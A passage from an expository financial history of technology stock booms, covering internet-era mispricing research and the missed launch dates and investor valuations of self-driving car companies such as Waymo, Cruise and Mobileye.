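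Many internet companies had few shares on sale because their founders, staff and early backers had signed "lock-up" agreements. These people usually sign such an agreement when a company first sells shares to the public, and it forbids them to sell for a fixed period, commonly six months. When the lock-up expires, they can put a large number of shares on the market at once. If they offer another 30 shares in the example, the price has to fall to about $50 to find enough buyers, even though nobody has changed their mind about the company.

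Ofek and Richardson studied prices from January 1998 to November 2000 and found that short sellers of internet shares had reached the limit of what they could borrow. Internet shares underperformed after lock-ups expired, with average excess returns as low as -33%. Expiry dates are public, so in an ordinary market traders would have sold in advance and prices would have fallen little at expiry. The underperformance is good evidence that something was stopping traders from selling early.

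Ofek and Richardson go further and link the collapse of 2000 to an unprecedented wave of lockup expiries and insider selling. This link is less certain, because many other things happened that spring, including the disappointing Christmas results, and Goldfarb and Kirsch mention that later work has challenged it.

The clearest proof that prices could be wrong came from Palm, a maker of handheld computers. On 2 March 2000 its parent, the network equipment maker 3Com, sold about 5% of Palm to the public. 3Com planned to give its own shareholders the rest later that year, just over one and a half Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day at $95.06. Each 3Com share therefore came with about $145 worth of Palm, plus a stake in 3Com's cash and other businesses, so it should have cost more than $145. It closed that day at $81.81. Investors were in effect valuing the rest of 3Com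 at minus $63 a share, or about minus $22 billion.

Anyone could see the discrepancy and, in principle, profit from it by buying 3Com and selling Palm short. In *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, Lamont and Thaler (2003) found that the mispricing lasted because Palm shares, most of which 3Com still held, were expensive or difficult to borrow. Lamont and Thaler also identified other technology companies with the same discrepancy between 1998 and 2000.

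The Palm case avoids the joint hypothesis problem because measuring the error only requires subtracting one price from another. But Lamont and Thaler found such errors in only a handful of companies, all with very few shares in circulation. Palm could have been far too expensive while most of the Nasdaq was priced correctly.

### How a boom and crash could happen without a mistake

Limits on short selling explain how a pricing mistake can last, but a boom and crash may not require a mistake. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) presents a mathematical model of an economy in which everyone is rational and share prices still boom and crash when a new technology takes over.

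The model begins with an invention that might raise productivity a lot or lower it, and nobody knows which. People dislike risk, so they don't convert the whole economy at once. A few small companies try the technology while everyone else carries on as before and watches the results.

Uncertainty makes these small companies more valuable. If a company's profits are certain to grow by 10% a year for fifteen years, they end up 4.2 times as large. If a second company's profits have an even chance of growing by 20% a year or not at all, they end up either 15.4 times as large or unchanged, for an average of 8.2 times. Because growth compounds, the good outcome exceeds the first company's result by much more than the bad outcome falls short of it. The uncertain company is therefore worth more, as long as investors can ignore the risk.

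At first, investors can diversify away the risk of a new technology. The companies are tiny and most inventions fail, so a failure hardly affects anyone's total wealth. Economists call this idiosyncratic risk, and investors who spread their money across many assets do not demand a higher return for bearing it.

Good results then raise expected profits, which pushes share prices up. They also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. After adoption, everyone's income depends on how productive the technology is, so the risk becomes systematic and investors can't diversify it away. They therefore apply a higher discount rate, which pushes prices down. Prices rise while adoption is unlikely, because the effect of higher expected profits is larger, but fall as adoption becomes nearly certain and the effect of the discount rate outweighs it.

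Pástor and Veronesi show the switch most clearly at the moment of decision. Imagine two economies in which people have almost the same estimate of the technology's benefit. In one the estimate falls just short of the level needed for adoption, and in the other it is just above it. The remaining uncertainty multiplies the price of the new companies by one of two factors:

Without adoption: exp(½ A²σ²)

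With adoption: exp(½ A²(1 − 2γ)σ²)

Here σ is the remaining uncertainty about the productivity gain, A is a number that grows with the years left for the gain to accumulate, and γ measures how much people dislike risk. In the paper's main version γ is 4, so the term in brackets is -7 and uncertainty now lowers the price instead of raising it. With the paper's other values, uncertainty raises the price by about 22% if the economy rejects the technology and lowers the price by about 75% if the economy adopts it.

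Investors in the model never expect a crash. The crash appears because historians look back only at technologies that were adopted. Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories, each starting with about a 2% chance of adoption. Across all of them, investors earned on average the fair return they had expected. In the few histories that ended in adoption, the average price of the new companies rose steeply and then fell for five years. In a tenth of these histories, the fall took less than 2.6 years.

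This makes it harder to infer dates from prices. In the earlier Waymo example, an even chance of $1 trillion in 11 years, discounted at 10% a year, justified a valuation of $175 billion. If success became certain but the discount rate rose to 20%, the value would fall to $135 billion, and an observer might mistake the drop for bad news about the technology.

### What the model predicts that a mania does not

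Irrational investors would explain why internet shares soared and crashed, but Pástor and Veronesi predict several further changes. The main one is in beta, which measures how far a share tends to move when the rest of the market moves by 1%. The beta of the new technology's companies should rise sharply as the technology's risk spreads to the whole economy. Share prices of ordinary companies should also become more volatile, though less so than those of the new companies. Both groups' share prices should reach bottom at the same time, when adoption is complete, and productivity should start to improve only then.

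They compared these predictions with American data for 1992 to 2005, using the Nasdaq for the new companies and the two older stock exchanges for the rest. Volatility here means the typical size of a year's price swings. The market-to-book ratio is a company's stock market value divided by the accounting value of its assets.

| Measure | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Beta of new companies | from 0.7 to 1.65 | from 1.0 (1997) to 2.0 (mid-2002) |
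| Volatility of new companies | up to more than 65% | from 11% (1995) to 47% (2002) |
| Volatility of other companies | doubles to 38% | from 8% (1995) to 21% (2002) |
| Fall in new companies' market-to-book ratio | 4.5 in 2.7 years | 5.3 in 2.7 years |

Both share indexes reached their low in October 2002, and productivity growth rose from about 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004. Pástor and Veronesi conclude that the internet's adoption became certain in 2002. They found a similar pattern for American railways, whose shares fell by 58% between June 1853 and October 1857 while other shares fell by 34%. The beta of railway shares rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to about 1.8 in 1856. Campbell and Turner found that Britain's railway boom fits the theory poorly. Other researchers studied 252 traditional companies that launched commercial websites, and found that companies launching before March 2000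 mostly took on idiosyncratic risk, while those launching later took on systematic risk.

These matches are impressive for a theory that doesn't assume investors were foolish, and the rise in beta is the hardest for rival theories to explain. But the evidence is less decisive than it looks. Pástor and Veronesi inferred from the prices, rather than observing independently, that the internet's adoption became certain in 2002, so the same data supply both the prediction and part of the test. Their beta for mid-2002 also averages the previous two years, when the crash took place. And the work on the 1920s suggests that a craze can also make shares move together.

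Pástor and Veronesi also acknowledge that their model cannot explain the unused fibre, because in it people invest almost nothing in the technology before adopting it. They accept that irrationality may have been part of the story. Nor can the model explain Palm's price, which implied that the rest of 3Com was worth less than zero, because no discount rate can produce a negative value. The most likely explanation of the internet boom combines risk and optimism. Rising risk may well have brought down the Nasdaq as a whole, including sound companies, while the most extreme prices were at companies such as eToys and Palm, where optimists largely set the price.

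### Famous booms and forgotten ones

Railways, radio and the internet are in this history because their shares boomed and crashed spectacularly. A list chosen that way cannot show how often new technologies cause bubbles, or what distinguishes the ones that do. Pástor and Veronesi point out that historians also tend to study technologies that succeeded, and few people write books about booms that didn't end in a crash.

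Goldfarb and Kirsch tried to get round this by starting from a list of 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, taken from studies of long-run economic growth. They checked each for a boom and bust in share prices, and found a strong one in radio, weaker ones in the telephone and television, and none in insulin, although insulin saved children who would otherwise have died of diabetes. They then applied the explanation they had developed to 30 more recent technologies, including the internet, liquid crystal displays and keyhole surgery.

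That explanation has four parts. The first is uncertainty, above all about which kind of business will make money from the technology. The second is publicly traded "pure-play" companies, whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the technology. The third is a shared story that leads people with different views to buy at the same time, often after a dramatic event. Charles Lindbergh's 1927 flight across the Atlantic, for example, preceded 127 share offerings by aviation companies. The fourth is an influx of novice investors. Venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10% of venture investments in the early 1990s and 40% by 2000.

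Their best evidence for the role of access comes from comparing investment in Charles Brush's electric lighting in Cleveland, Ohio, and London. In 1879 Brush lit a square in Cleveland with twelve arc lamps that people could see for miles. A small group of wealthy locals financed his company, ordinary people had almost no way to buy the shares, and no bubble followed. In London anyone could buy shares in the companies that used his system, and the stock exchange gave traders two weeks to pay. British electrical companies registered £9 million of capital in the first five months of 1882. In mid-May the main Brush company lost £600,000 of its value in three days. Both cities had the same technology, so the technology cannot by itself explain why only London had a bubble.

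Some of the theory is true by definition, however. Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a "bubble" only if novices poured in and a recognisable story went with it, so their bubbles always involve novices and stories. Whether the four conditions predict booms and busts in general is an empirical question, and they claim only that the conditions make them more likely. They also discuss technologies that met the conditions and produced no bubble. When the book came out in 2019, Goldfarb said that a bubble was forming in self-driving cars, a prediction that can be checked against later share prices and funding rounds.

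### How often a steep rise ends in a crash

In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019) tested an argument by Eugene Fama, the economist most closely associated with the efficient market hypothesis, that nobody could reliably identify a bubble before it burst. They selected booms by price alone, searching American industry returns from 1926 to 2014 for every industry whose shares had more than doubled in two years and beaten the market by more than 100%. To exclude recoveries from earlier falls, they also required a gain of at least 50% over five years. They then counted a crash if the shares fell by 40% or more within a two-year period.

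Forty booms qualified, and 21 of them ended in a crash. The larger the rise, the greater the danger.

| Rise over two years beyond the market's | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 53% |
| 150% | 80% |

Yet Fama was right about average returns, which were not unusually low after these booms because many of the industries that did not crash kept rising. Health care shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, gained over 65% a year for the next three years, and had no serious fall until 1981. An investor who sold every industry that had doubled would have avoided 21 crashes but missed the gains that made up for them.

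Greenwood and colleagues found warning signs that separated the booms that crashed from those that continued. These included volatility, heavy trading, the amount of new shares issued, and the path of prices on the way up. The same signs helped predict returns, which is evidence against the strict view that nobody can spot a bubble. They found similar results in data from foreign markets from 1985 to 2014.

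Forty cases in 89 years is a small sample for learning several warning signs at once, and the effective sample is even smaller because industries tend to boom together when the whole market is high. Greenwood (2018) warned in a presentation that such episodes are not a "particularly fertile field" for testing market efficiency. A crash after a steep rise may mean that investors were foolish, that they made a fair bet and lost, or, in Pástor and Veronesi's account, that the technology was about to succeed.

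The odds are much better for whole national stock markets. PBS's *With market bubbles, what goes up doesn't always come down* describes research by the economist William Goetzmann, who found that a boom makes a crash more likely but that the likelihood stays low. The great majority of markets that doubled in a single calendar year did not go on to lose those gains. Part of the difference comes from what he counted. A market that doubles and then falls by 40% has crashed by Greenwood's definition but has still kept some of its gains. A national market also holds many industries, so gains in one technology can offset losses in another, a protection that shareholders in RCA or eToys did not have.

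## Self-driving cars to 2017: the promised dates and the first prices

Railway promoters told investors how much money a line would make, whereas companies developing self-driving cars more often told them when the cars would arrive. Between 2012 and 2019 their executives usually gave dates one to five years away, and nearly all of those dates passed without the promised service. In 2016 and 2017, when most of the promised dates were still in the future, General Motors (GM), Ford and Intel committed about $17 billion to three companies in the field.

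### From desert races to public roads

DARPA, the American military's research agency, started the modern effort with prize races for cars with nobody on board. In the first, in March 2004, no vehicle got much further than seven miles into a desert course of about 140 miles. Five vehicles finished a 132-mile course the next year. Six finished the 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, which required them to drive about 60 miles among other traffic on the streets of a disused air base.

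Google hired several of the leading engineers from these races for the project it began in 2009. By September 2012 its dozen cars had driven more than 300,000 miles without an accident, according to Google's figures in MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012). That month California's governor, Jerry Brown, rode in one to sign a law allowing tests on public roads. Claims Journal's *California Governor Gives Green Light to Driverless Cars* (2012) reported that the car steered itself, but a Google engineer, Chris Urmson, sat in the driver's seat.

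Having someone in that seat makes the technical problem much easier. In driver assistance, the car steers and brakes while a human watches the road and corrects its mistakes. Tesla's Autopilot, which went on sale in 2014 using technology from the Israeli company Mobileye, worked this way. A car with nobody at the wheel has to handle its own mistakes, so a system that needs help once every thousand miles may work well as driver assistance but be useless as a taxi. Ford decided not to move gradually from driver assistance to driverless cars. Its chief executive, Mark Fields, thought it too risky for a car to hand control back to a human who had stopped paying attention, according to *Ford plans self-driving car for ride share fleets in 2021* (Sage and Lienert, 2016).

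### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

American drivers have a reported crash about once every 526,000 miles. A car that crashed once every 1,000 miles would crash hundreds of times as often, yet it would still complete a 20-mile demonstration drive without a crash 98% of the time. Passengers would therefore learn almost nothing from a crash-free demonstration about whether the car was as safe as a human driver. Even a 2,800-mile drive from Los Angeles to New York would be a weak test, because a car that crashed once every 10,000 miles would complete it without a crash about three times in four.

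Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for RAND, worked out how much driving would be enough. If a car drives n miles without a failure, the formula is:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Here R is the chance of driving one mile without a failure, and C is how confident the testers want to be that the car is at least that reliable. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which makes R 0.9999999891. To show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

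| What the testers want to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if the test cars have no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Better than human drivers, if the true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015, less than even the smallest figure in the table, and had been in 11 crashes. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone and would need other methods, such as simulation.

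The calculation is about proving that a car is safe, and a car could be safe long before anyone could prove it. But it means that in 2016 nobody, including executives and investors, had enough data to say how far the best cars were from matching human drivers' fatality rate. Any date for removing the driver depended on when that gap would close.

### The dates executives gave

Ford (2016) published its date in a press release, and Zimmer's essay *Lyft Co-Founder* gave one for the ride-hailing company Lyft. The other executives gave their dates aloud. Mountain View Voice (2012) reported what Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told the audience when Brown signed the law. Insurance Journal's *GM Plans Fleets of Autonomous Robo-Taxis by 2019* (2017) quoted GM's president, Dan Ammann, from a conference call, and Business Insider's *Elon Musk* (2016) quoted Tesla's chief executive about a drive across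 the country. Dennin's *Tesla Autonomy Day* collected Musk's other dates.

Urmson's first date is less well documented. The roboticist Rodney Brooks's 2019 essay *AGI Has Been Delayed* repeats a journalist's summary of it. Urmson made the remark in a 2015 TED talk, when he led Google's project and his elder son was eleven. The source for Urmson's 2019 forecast, made in an interview with The Verge, is a reader's comment under Brooks's essay.

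| Speaker and date | Words | Promised for | Kind of statement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | "You can count on one hand the number of years" before people can use the cars | 2017 | Forecast | Missed by three years |
| Chris Urmson, Google, 2015 | Hoped his son would not need a driver's licence (a summary of his words) | About 2020 | Goal | Missed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, December 2015 | "I think we will have complete autonomy in approximately two years" | End of 2017 | Forecast | Missed |
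| Ford, August 2016 | Stated its "intent" to run a "fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle" in large numbers as a taxi or shared ride | 2021 | Goal | Missed |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Driverless fleets "will account for the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years" | 2021 | Forecast | Missed; Lyft sold its self-driving unit that year |
| Elon Musk, October 2016 | A car will drive itself "all the way from LA to New York" | End of 2017 | Goal | Missed |
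| Dan Ammann, GM, November 2017 | "ready to deploy this technology, in large scale", at the current rate of progress | 2019 | Conditional forecast | GM's Cruise unit dropped the date in July 2019 |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | "we will have over a million robo taxis on the road" | 2020 | Forecast, hedged on regulation | Missed; there were none |
| Chris Urmson, Aurora, April 2019 | "small-scale deployments in the next five years" | 2024 | Forecast | Came true in 2020 |

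"Level 4" in Ford's statement means a car needs no human help but can drive only in certain places or conditions. Level 5 means it can drive anywhere a human could.

Brin also said that Google employees would test the cars in the next year and the public would get them "several years after that". According to other reports of the same event, he predicted commercial service within a decade. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix about three years after the 2017 deadline and two years before the end of that decade.

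Urmson's later forecast was misread in the same way. Brooks took "30 to 50 years" as Urmson's estimate of how far away fully driverless cars were, but in the interview Urmson had expected small services within five years and a gradual spread over the following decades. That was a good forecast of capability, but he overestimated deployment. In another 2019 interview, he expected tens of thousands of vehicles within five years, and far fewer were running by then.

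### Goals, forecasts and hedges

Ford stated both a goal and a forecast on the same day. Its press release described an "intent", but Fields told an audience in Silicon Valley that Ford would be mass-producing fully autonomous vehicles within five years, "driver not required" (Gritzinger, 2016, *‘Driver Not Required’ by 2021, Ford Says*). Ford's chief technical officer said that a lot of engineering remained to be done.

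GM's 2019 date assumed that the company would keep improving exponentially. According to WardsAuto, Ammann told investors that GM would have to deliver "some very extreme performance improvements" to meet the date, but said that it had been improving exponentially for some time.

Companies may word their goals carefully for protection under American law, even when they have no private doubts. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* describes a 2021 ruling on Tesla's car production targets. The court held that the law can protect a company's stated goals from investors' lawsuits if the company publishes meaningful warnings with them.

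Musk often mentioned regulators. In October 2016 he said that Tesla would need time to validate its software and get approval, according to Fortune (2016). In April 2019 he said that robotaxis would not have approval everywhere in 2020. But he also expected Tesla to be confident by mid-2020 that people in its cars would not need to touch the wheel or look out of the window. In September 2024, BNN Bloomberg (2024) noted that Tesla's system still needed constant supervision. Musk's mid-2020 forecast was about technology, so slow regulators cannot explain why it failed.

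The drive across the country did not depend on public approval of a taxi service. Tesla missed the 2017 date because the code was not ready, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Tesla to Launch Cross-Country Road Trip in Self Driving Car*. In February 2018 Musk said the drive would probably happen within "three months, six months at the outside". Tesla had still not made the drive by May 2019.

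Investors could have used these delays to correct Musk's forecasts. In June 2015 he expected full self-driving by June 2018. In February 2019 he expected people to be able to sleep in their cars by about the end of 2020. His date had slipped by 30 months in 44 months. If it had kept slipping at that rate, full self-driving would have arrived in late 2024. This estimate is rough because it treats two slightly different promises as one, but it would have served an investor better than Musk's own dates.

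### What GM, Ford and Intel bought

GM announced in March 2016 that it was buying Cruise, a San Francisco start-up with about 40 employees. Reporters estimated the price at $1 billion, or about $25 million per employee. GM later reported a cost at closing of $581 million in cash and shares, and the higher figure probably included payments that depended on staff staying. Cruise had almost no revenue, so its price depended more on the prospects for driverless cars than the other two did. Even so, GM also got a team of engineers who were hard to hire, and software it could develop for cars from its own factories. It had invested $500 million in Lyft that January, which gave it a possible way to reach passengers.

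In February 2017 Ford said it would invest $1 billion over five years in Argo AI, a company only a few months old whose founders had worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber. Ford would pay the money gradually as Argo developed the software for the promised 2021 car, so the sum was closer to a research budget than a purchase price, and it does not show what Ford thought Argo was worth at the time. Ford also got a majority stake, the prospect of selling the software to other companies, and a way to offer engineers shares in a start-up, something a large carmaker could not easily offer.

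Intel's purchase of Mobileye was far larger. In March 2017 Intel agreed to pay $63.54 a share, about a third above the previous trading day's price, which valued Mobileye at $15.3 billion. Mobileye already sold cameras, chips and software for driver assistance to most of the world's big carmakers. Its 2016 revenue was $358 million, up by nearly half from 2015, and its profit was $108 million, so Intel paid about 43 times revenue and 141 times profit.

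Driver assistance could explain much of the price, even at those multiples. Suppose Mobileye's profit from its existing products had grown by 40% a year for five years, to about $580 million, and investors then valued the company at 25 times profit. It would have been worth $14.5 billion in 2022, or about $9 billion in 2017 at a discount rate of 10%. On these assumptions, Intel paid roughly $6 billion for everything else, including driverless cars, the fit with its own chips, and the premium it needed to persuade shareholders to sell. Assuming slower growth would make the implied bet on driverless cars larger.

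### Why the dates are weak evidence of what executives believed

Executives had reasons to give early dates whether or not they believed them. In 2016, Ford's head of research, Ken Washington, said that Ford wanted to signal its intentions while many details were still undecided: "We're saying to partners, we are the winning partner." A project with a launch date is also easier to recruit for than open-ended research, and in the press release that gave the 2021 date, Ford announced that it was doubling its Silicon Valley staff.

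Rivalry also encouraged early dates. Fortune (2017) pointed out that GM's target was two years ahead of Ford's, and GM told investors that being first mattered. Zimmer made his prediction about driverless Lyft rides while Uber, Lyft's main competitor, was starting to carry passengers in Pittsburgh in self-driving cars with human backup drivers, according to Claims Journal (2016). After Musk promised the drive across the country, an analyst quoted in SupplyChainBrain's *Tesla Challenges Regulators to Catch up to Driverless Car Technology* (2016) expected the announcement to put pressure on regulators and other carmakers.

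Companies also gave some dates when they wanted money or a higher share price. GM gave its date at an event for analysts and institutional investors, where its finance chief said the new business was "potentially bigger than our current core business", as WSVN reported. Musk promised a million robotaxis amid growing doubts about Tesla's finances, according to Reisinger (2019), in *3 Takeaways From Tesla's Autonomy Day Event*. Ten days later, Tesla set out to raise about $2 billion.

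A motive to exaggerate does not prove that anyone lied. Tesla's shareholders sued over statements Musk made between 2019 and 2023, and lost. The Ninth Circuit's *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025) found that at least four of the eight statements about timing were clearly opinions, and that the shareholders had not adequately alleged that Musk did not believe them. Musk had made nearly $34 billion in profit selling Tesla shares during the period, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Shareholder Lawsuit Against Tesla, Musk Over Self-Driving Promises* (2024). The appeals court gave this little weight, partly because he may have needed the cash to buy Twitter. The case was dismissed before trial, so no court decided what Musk believed.

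Tesla had given California's regulators a more innocent explanation, that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement". Ammann's forecast for GM used the same method, which can produce almost any date. In 2012 Brin said that Google's cars had gone about 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention by the driver. If that distance doubled every year, it would reach 526,000 miles, the human average between reported crashes, in a little over three years, and 92 million miles, the human average between deaths, in nearly eleven years. If it doubled every six months, the times would be under two years and about five and a half years. The comparison is loose because interventions are not crashes, but an honest engineer could have defended any date from 2014 to 2023.

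### Whether buyers relied on the dates

The three big buyers do not seem to have relied much on other people's dates. GM bought Cruise about twenty months before announcing the 2019 target, so the purchase led to the promise. Ford set its own date of 2021 six months before it backed Argo, and its five years of funding ran just past the end of that year. Intel justified the Mobileye deal with a forecast that the market for vehicle systems, data and services could reach $70 billion by 2030, nine years after Ford's date.

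Stock market investors also seem to have been sceptical. Tesla's shares fell by 3.85% on the day Musk promised a million robotaxis, according to GuruFocus' *Tesla Inc to Host Autonomy Investor Day Transcript* (2019). Other news may explain the fall, since Tesla was about to report its results and a video that appeared to show one of its cars catching fire had just spread online. But investors who believed the promise should have pushed the price up sharply. At the event, Musk also said of some of the projected earnings for robotaxi owners, "We just randomly threw some numbers on there", according to The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019).

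When Cruise gave up its 2019 date that July, GM's shares fell by at most 0.6% in early trading, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). That was about $350 million for a company worth nearly $60 billion. Investors may have expected the delay or never put much value on the date.

Private investors may have taken GM's timetable more seriously. Cruise raised $7.25 billion in the year before it dropped its 2019 launch date, from investors including the Japanese group SoftBank, Honda and the fund manager T. Rowe Price, according to Claims Journal's *GM Cruise to Delay Commercial Launch of Self-Driving Cars to Beyond 2019* (2019). They could not sell as easily as GM's shareholders when the date slipped. But if they expected Cruise to dominate a large market eventually, a delay of a year or two would have cost them little. At a discount rate of 10%, a payoff that arrives two years late loses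 about 17% of its value.

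## Self-driving cars from 2018 to 2021: the highest valuations

Analysts valued self-driving companies most highly in 2018, and most of the leading start-ups raised money at their highest valuations within the next three years. Yet until October 2020, the general public could not hail any of these companies' cars without a safety driver.

### Morgan Stanley's estimates for Waymo

In May 2017 Morgan Stanley suggested that Waymo could be worth $70 billion, more than GM, Ford or Tesla. Its main assumption was that by 2030 Waymo would have about three million cars each driving 65,000 miles a year, or 195 billion miles a year altogether (Shen, 2017, *Google Might Be Sitting on a $70 Billion Rival to Uber*). By the end of 2018, Waymo's cars had driven little more than 10 million miles in total.

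By August 2018 the estimate had risen to $175 billion. The bank's forecast now extended to 2040, when it expected Waymo to have $724 billion of revenue and $92 billion of operating profit, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomous Ridesharing Network Worth 10% Of Waymo, Morgan Stanley Claims*. The $175 billion makes sense as Waymo's value in 2018. If investors in 2040 paid fifteen times operating profit, Waymo would then be worth $1.38 trillion, which is equivalent to about $170 billion in 2018 at a discount rate of 10%. CleanTechnica took the $175 billion to be Waymo's value in 2040, but that can't be right, because a company earning $92 billion a year would be worth far more than two years' profit.

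This rough calculation treats success as certain and ignores whatever Waymo would earn or lose before 2040. It is also very sensitive to the discount rate. The same $1.38 trillion is worth $254 billion in 2018 at 8% and $114 billion at 12%. An analyst could therefore move the estimate by $140 billion without changing their view of self-driving cars.

Weiss Ratings' *100 Billion More Reasons Why Alphabet Spells Big Profits* attributed $90 billion of the $175 billion, about half, to logistics (driverless trucks and delivery vans) rather than taxis.

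In September 2019 the bank cut its estimate to $105 billion. If delay had been the only reason, the valuation formula gives its length at a discount rate of 10%:

T = ln(175 / 105) / ln(1.10) = 5.4 years

Investors would have faced a wait 5.4 years longer than they had expected in August 2018. Because thirteen months had passed, the expected date of success would have been nearly six and a half years later.

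According to Bloomberg, the bank also expected the ride service to be less profitable, since Waymo would be paying more safety drivers and losing money for longer, and it thought driverless logistics was developing more slowly. Sherwood News' *Alphabet's self-driving car company loses 40% of its value* (2019) reported that the analysts had put lower revenue into their model of Waymo's future profits. A two-year delay alone would have reduced the $175 billion valuation only to about $145 billion, and lower profits could have accounted for the other $40 billion of the cut. Delay caused some of the lower profit, because a company has to pay safety drivers for as long as it needs them. The two valuations don't show how much of the cut came from each cause, and anyone who attributed all of it to delay would have become too pessimistic about the date.

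Morgan Stanley lowered its estimate for Tesla while raising its estimate for Waymo. In 2015 its auto analyst, Adam Jonas, thought a Tesla ride service could be worth as much as $244 per Tesla share. Transport Topics' *Tesla’s RoboTaxi Worth a Fraction of Waymo, Morgan Stanley Says* reported that by September 2018 he had cut this to $95 a share, or $17.7 billion in total. Most of his reasons concerned competition. Tesla had said little about its plans, it paid more for capital than Alphabet did, and a large technology company could afford to charge less for rides and make money from passengers' data. Jonas still expected Tesla to have more vehicles and more revenue than Waymo in 2030, with Waymo overtaking it a few years later. His 61% cut therefore mainly reflected his view of who would profit from driverless cars, and is weak evidence about when they would work.

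### The UBS forecast

In May 2018, UBS forecast that 26 million robotaxis would be in operation by 2030, with demand taking off around 2026, according to Autovista24's *Car-sharing companies state aims as rapid market growth predicted* (2018). It expected Waymo to take in $114 billion in 2030 from four businesses, which Business Insider's *Waymo has finally launched its self-driving taxi service* (2018) lists as robotaxi rides, maps, an operating system for other companies' cars, and sales to passengers during rides. At the time, Waymo was planning to buy 82,000 vehicles, as Pulse 2.0 reported, so UBS was forecasting more than 300 times that many robotaxis.

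The bank's range for Waymo's value ran from $25 billion to $135 billion, a factor of 5.4. An extra delay of nearly 18 years, at a discount rate of 10%, would reduce the value by the same factor, as would a drop in the chance of success from 90% to 17%.

UBS had interviewed 22 industry experts and forecast revenue from each part of the business, so it knew about as much as an outsider could. By publishing such a wide range, it conceded that it could not use this knowledge to value Waymo precisely. The range included Morgan Stanley's 2019 estimate of $105 billion, the $30 billion valuation from Waymo's first outside round in 2020, and the $126 billion valuation reported by Fortune (2026). An investor could not have used a forecast consistent with all three valuations to decide whether to buy at any of them. Publishing a range was still more honest than publishing a single number. Quartz, like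 many readers since, picked out the central figure of $75 billion, which makes the estimate look much more certain than it was.

### What investors paid

ABI Research's *As Valuations for Self-Driving Technology Craters, Amazon Buys Zoox* (2020) treated Waymo's $30 billion valuation as a plunge from $175 billion, but no deal had been made at the higher figure. Valuations set by actual deals held steady or rose at four of the best-known companies and fell sharply at two others.

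| Company | Earlier valuation | Later valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | about $30 billion (March 2020) | more than $30 billion (June 2021) |
| Cruise | $11.5 billion (May 2018), $19 billion (May 2019) | $30 billion (January 2021) |
| Argo AI | more than $7 billion (July 2019) | $7.5 billion (July 2020) |
| Aurora | $2.5 billion (2019) | $10 billion (December 2020) |
| Uber's self-driving unit | $7.25 billion (April 2019) | $4 billion (December 2020) |
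| Zoox | $3.2 billion (2018) | about $1.3 billion (June 2020) |

Waymo kept adding investors to its first round and had raised $3.2 billion by the end of July 2020, according to its *T. Rowe Price, Perry Creek Capital, Fidelity, and others join first round* (2020). An analyst quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo, Worth Way Less Than First Thought, Is Pondering Its Future* (2020) thought that outside money would help Alphabet limit its losses if the project failed. In June 2021 Waymo raised another $2.5 billion at a valuation of more than $30 billion, according to South China Morning Post's *Self-driving tech company Waymo adds US$2.5 billion to war chest*. At least ten of the twelve investors named in Waymo's *Transforming mobility with the confidence of world-class investors* (2021) had also invested the year before, so the second price mostly reflected the opinion of the same investors.

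Cruise's rising valuation is harder to connect with progress. When Cruise (2019) announced its $19 billion valuation in May 2019, GM still hoped to start a ride service by the end of the year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *GM's Cruise valuation swells to US$19 billion as T. Rowe buys in* (2019). Cruise gave up that date in July. Eighteen months later it had no paying customers, but Microsoft (2021) joined GM, Honda and others in investing more than $2 billion at a $30 billion valuation.

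Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt called its $30 billion valuation a "vanity metric" and contrasted it with "0 million customers", according to Just Auto. He argued that investors were crowding into the few likely winners because very few companies could gather the engineers, money and manufacturing skill they needed, and most would end up worthless. If Vogt was right, Cruise could become more valuable whenever a rival dropped out, even if driverless cars were no closer. Richard Windsor, an independent analyst, doubted that the leaders were so far ahead. He expected more companies to survive and compete, and blamed the valuations on "hype, speculation and fear of missing out".

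Cruise's valuation may have risen for reasons that had nothing to do with cars. Between its two funding rounds, the Nasdaq index rose by about two thirds, slightly more than Cruise's valuation did. Investors were paying more for technology companies of almost every kind.

The two companies that lost value had more specific troubles. According to The Robot Report, Uber's unit had reportedly spent nearly $3 billion on cars that could hardly drive half a mile without a problem. The Irish Times' *Uber sells self-driving car division to Aurora Innovation* describes how investors spent months urging Uber's chief executive to rethink the project. Uber then transferred the unit to Aurora, which was led by Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's self-driving project.

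Zoox was building a robotaxi from scratch and had hoped to run it without a driver by 2020, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Buys Driverless Startup Zoox, Cites Ride-Hailing Prowess*. Instead, it was spending more than $30 million a month and expected to run out of cash in July 2020. Amazon agreed to buy it in late June for $1.3 billion in cash, according to Nellis and Lee, who saw the deal documents for Reuters. A company weeks from running out of money has little bargaining power, so this price may have been too low as a forecast, just as other valuations were too high.

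### Why headline valuations run high

Investors in start-ups usually buy preferred shares, which carry protections that the ordinary shares of founders and employees lack. A headline valuation is the price of the newest preferred share multiplied by the total number of shares, as though every share were worth the same.

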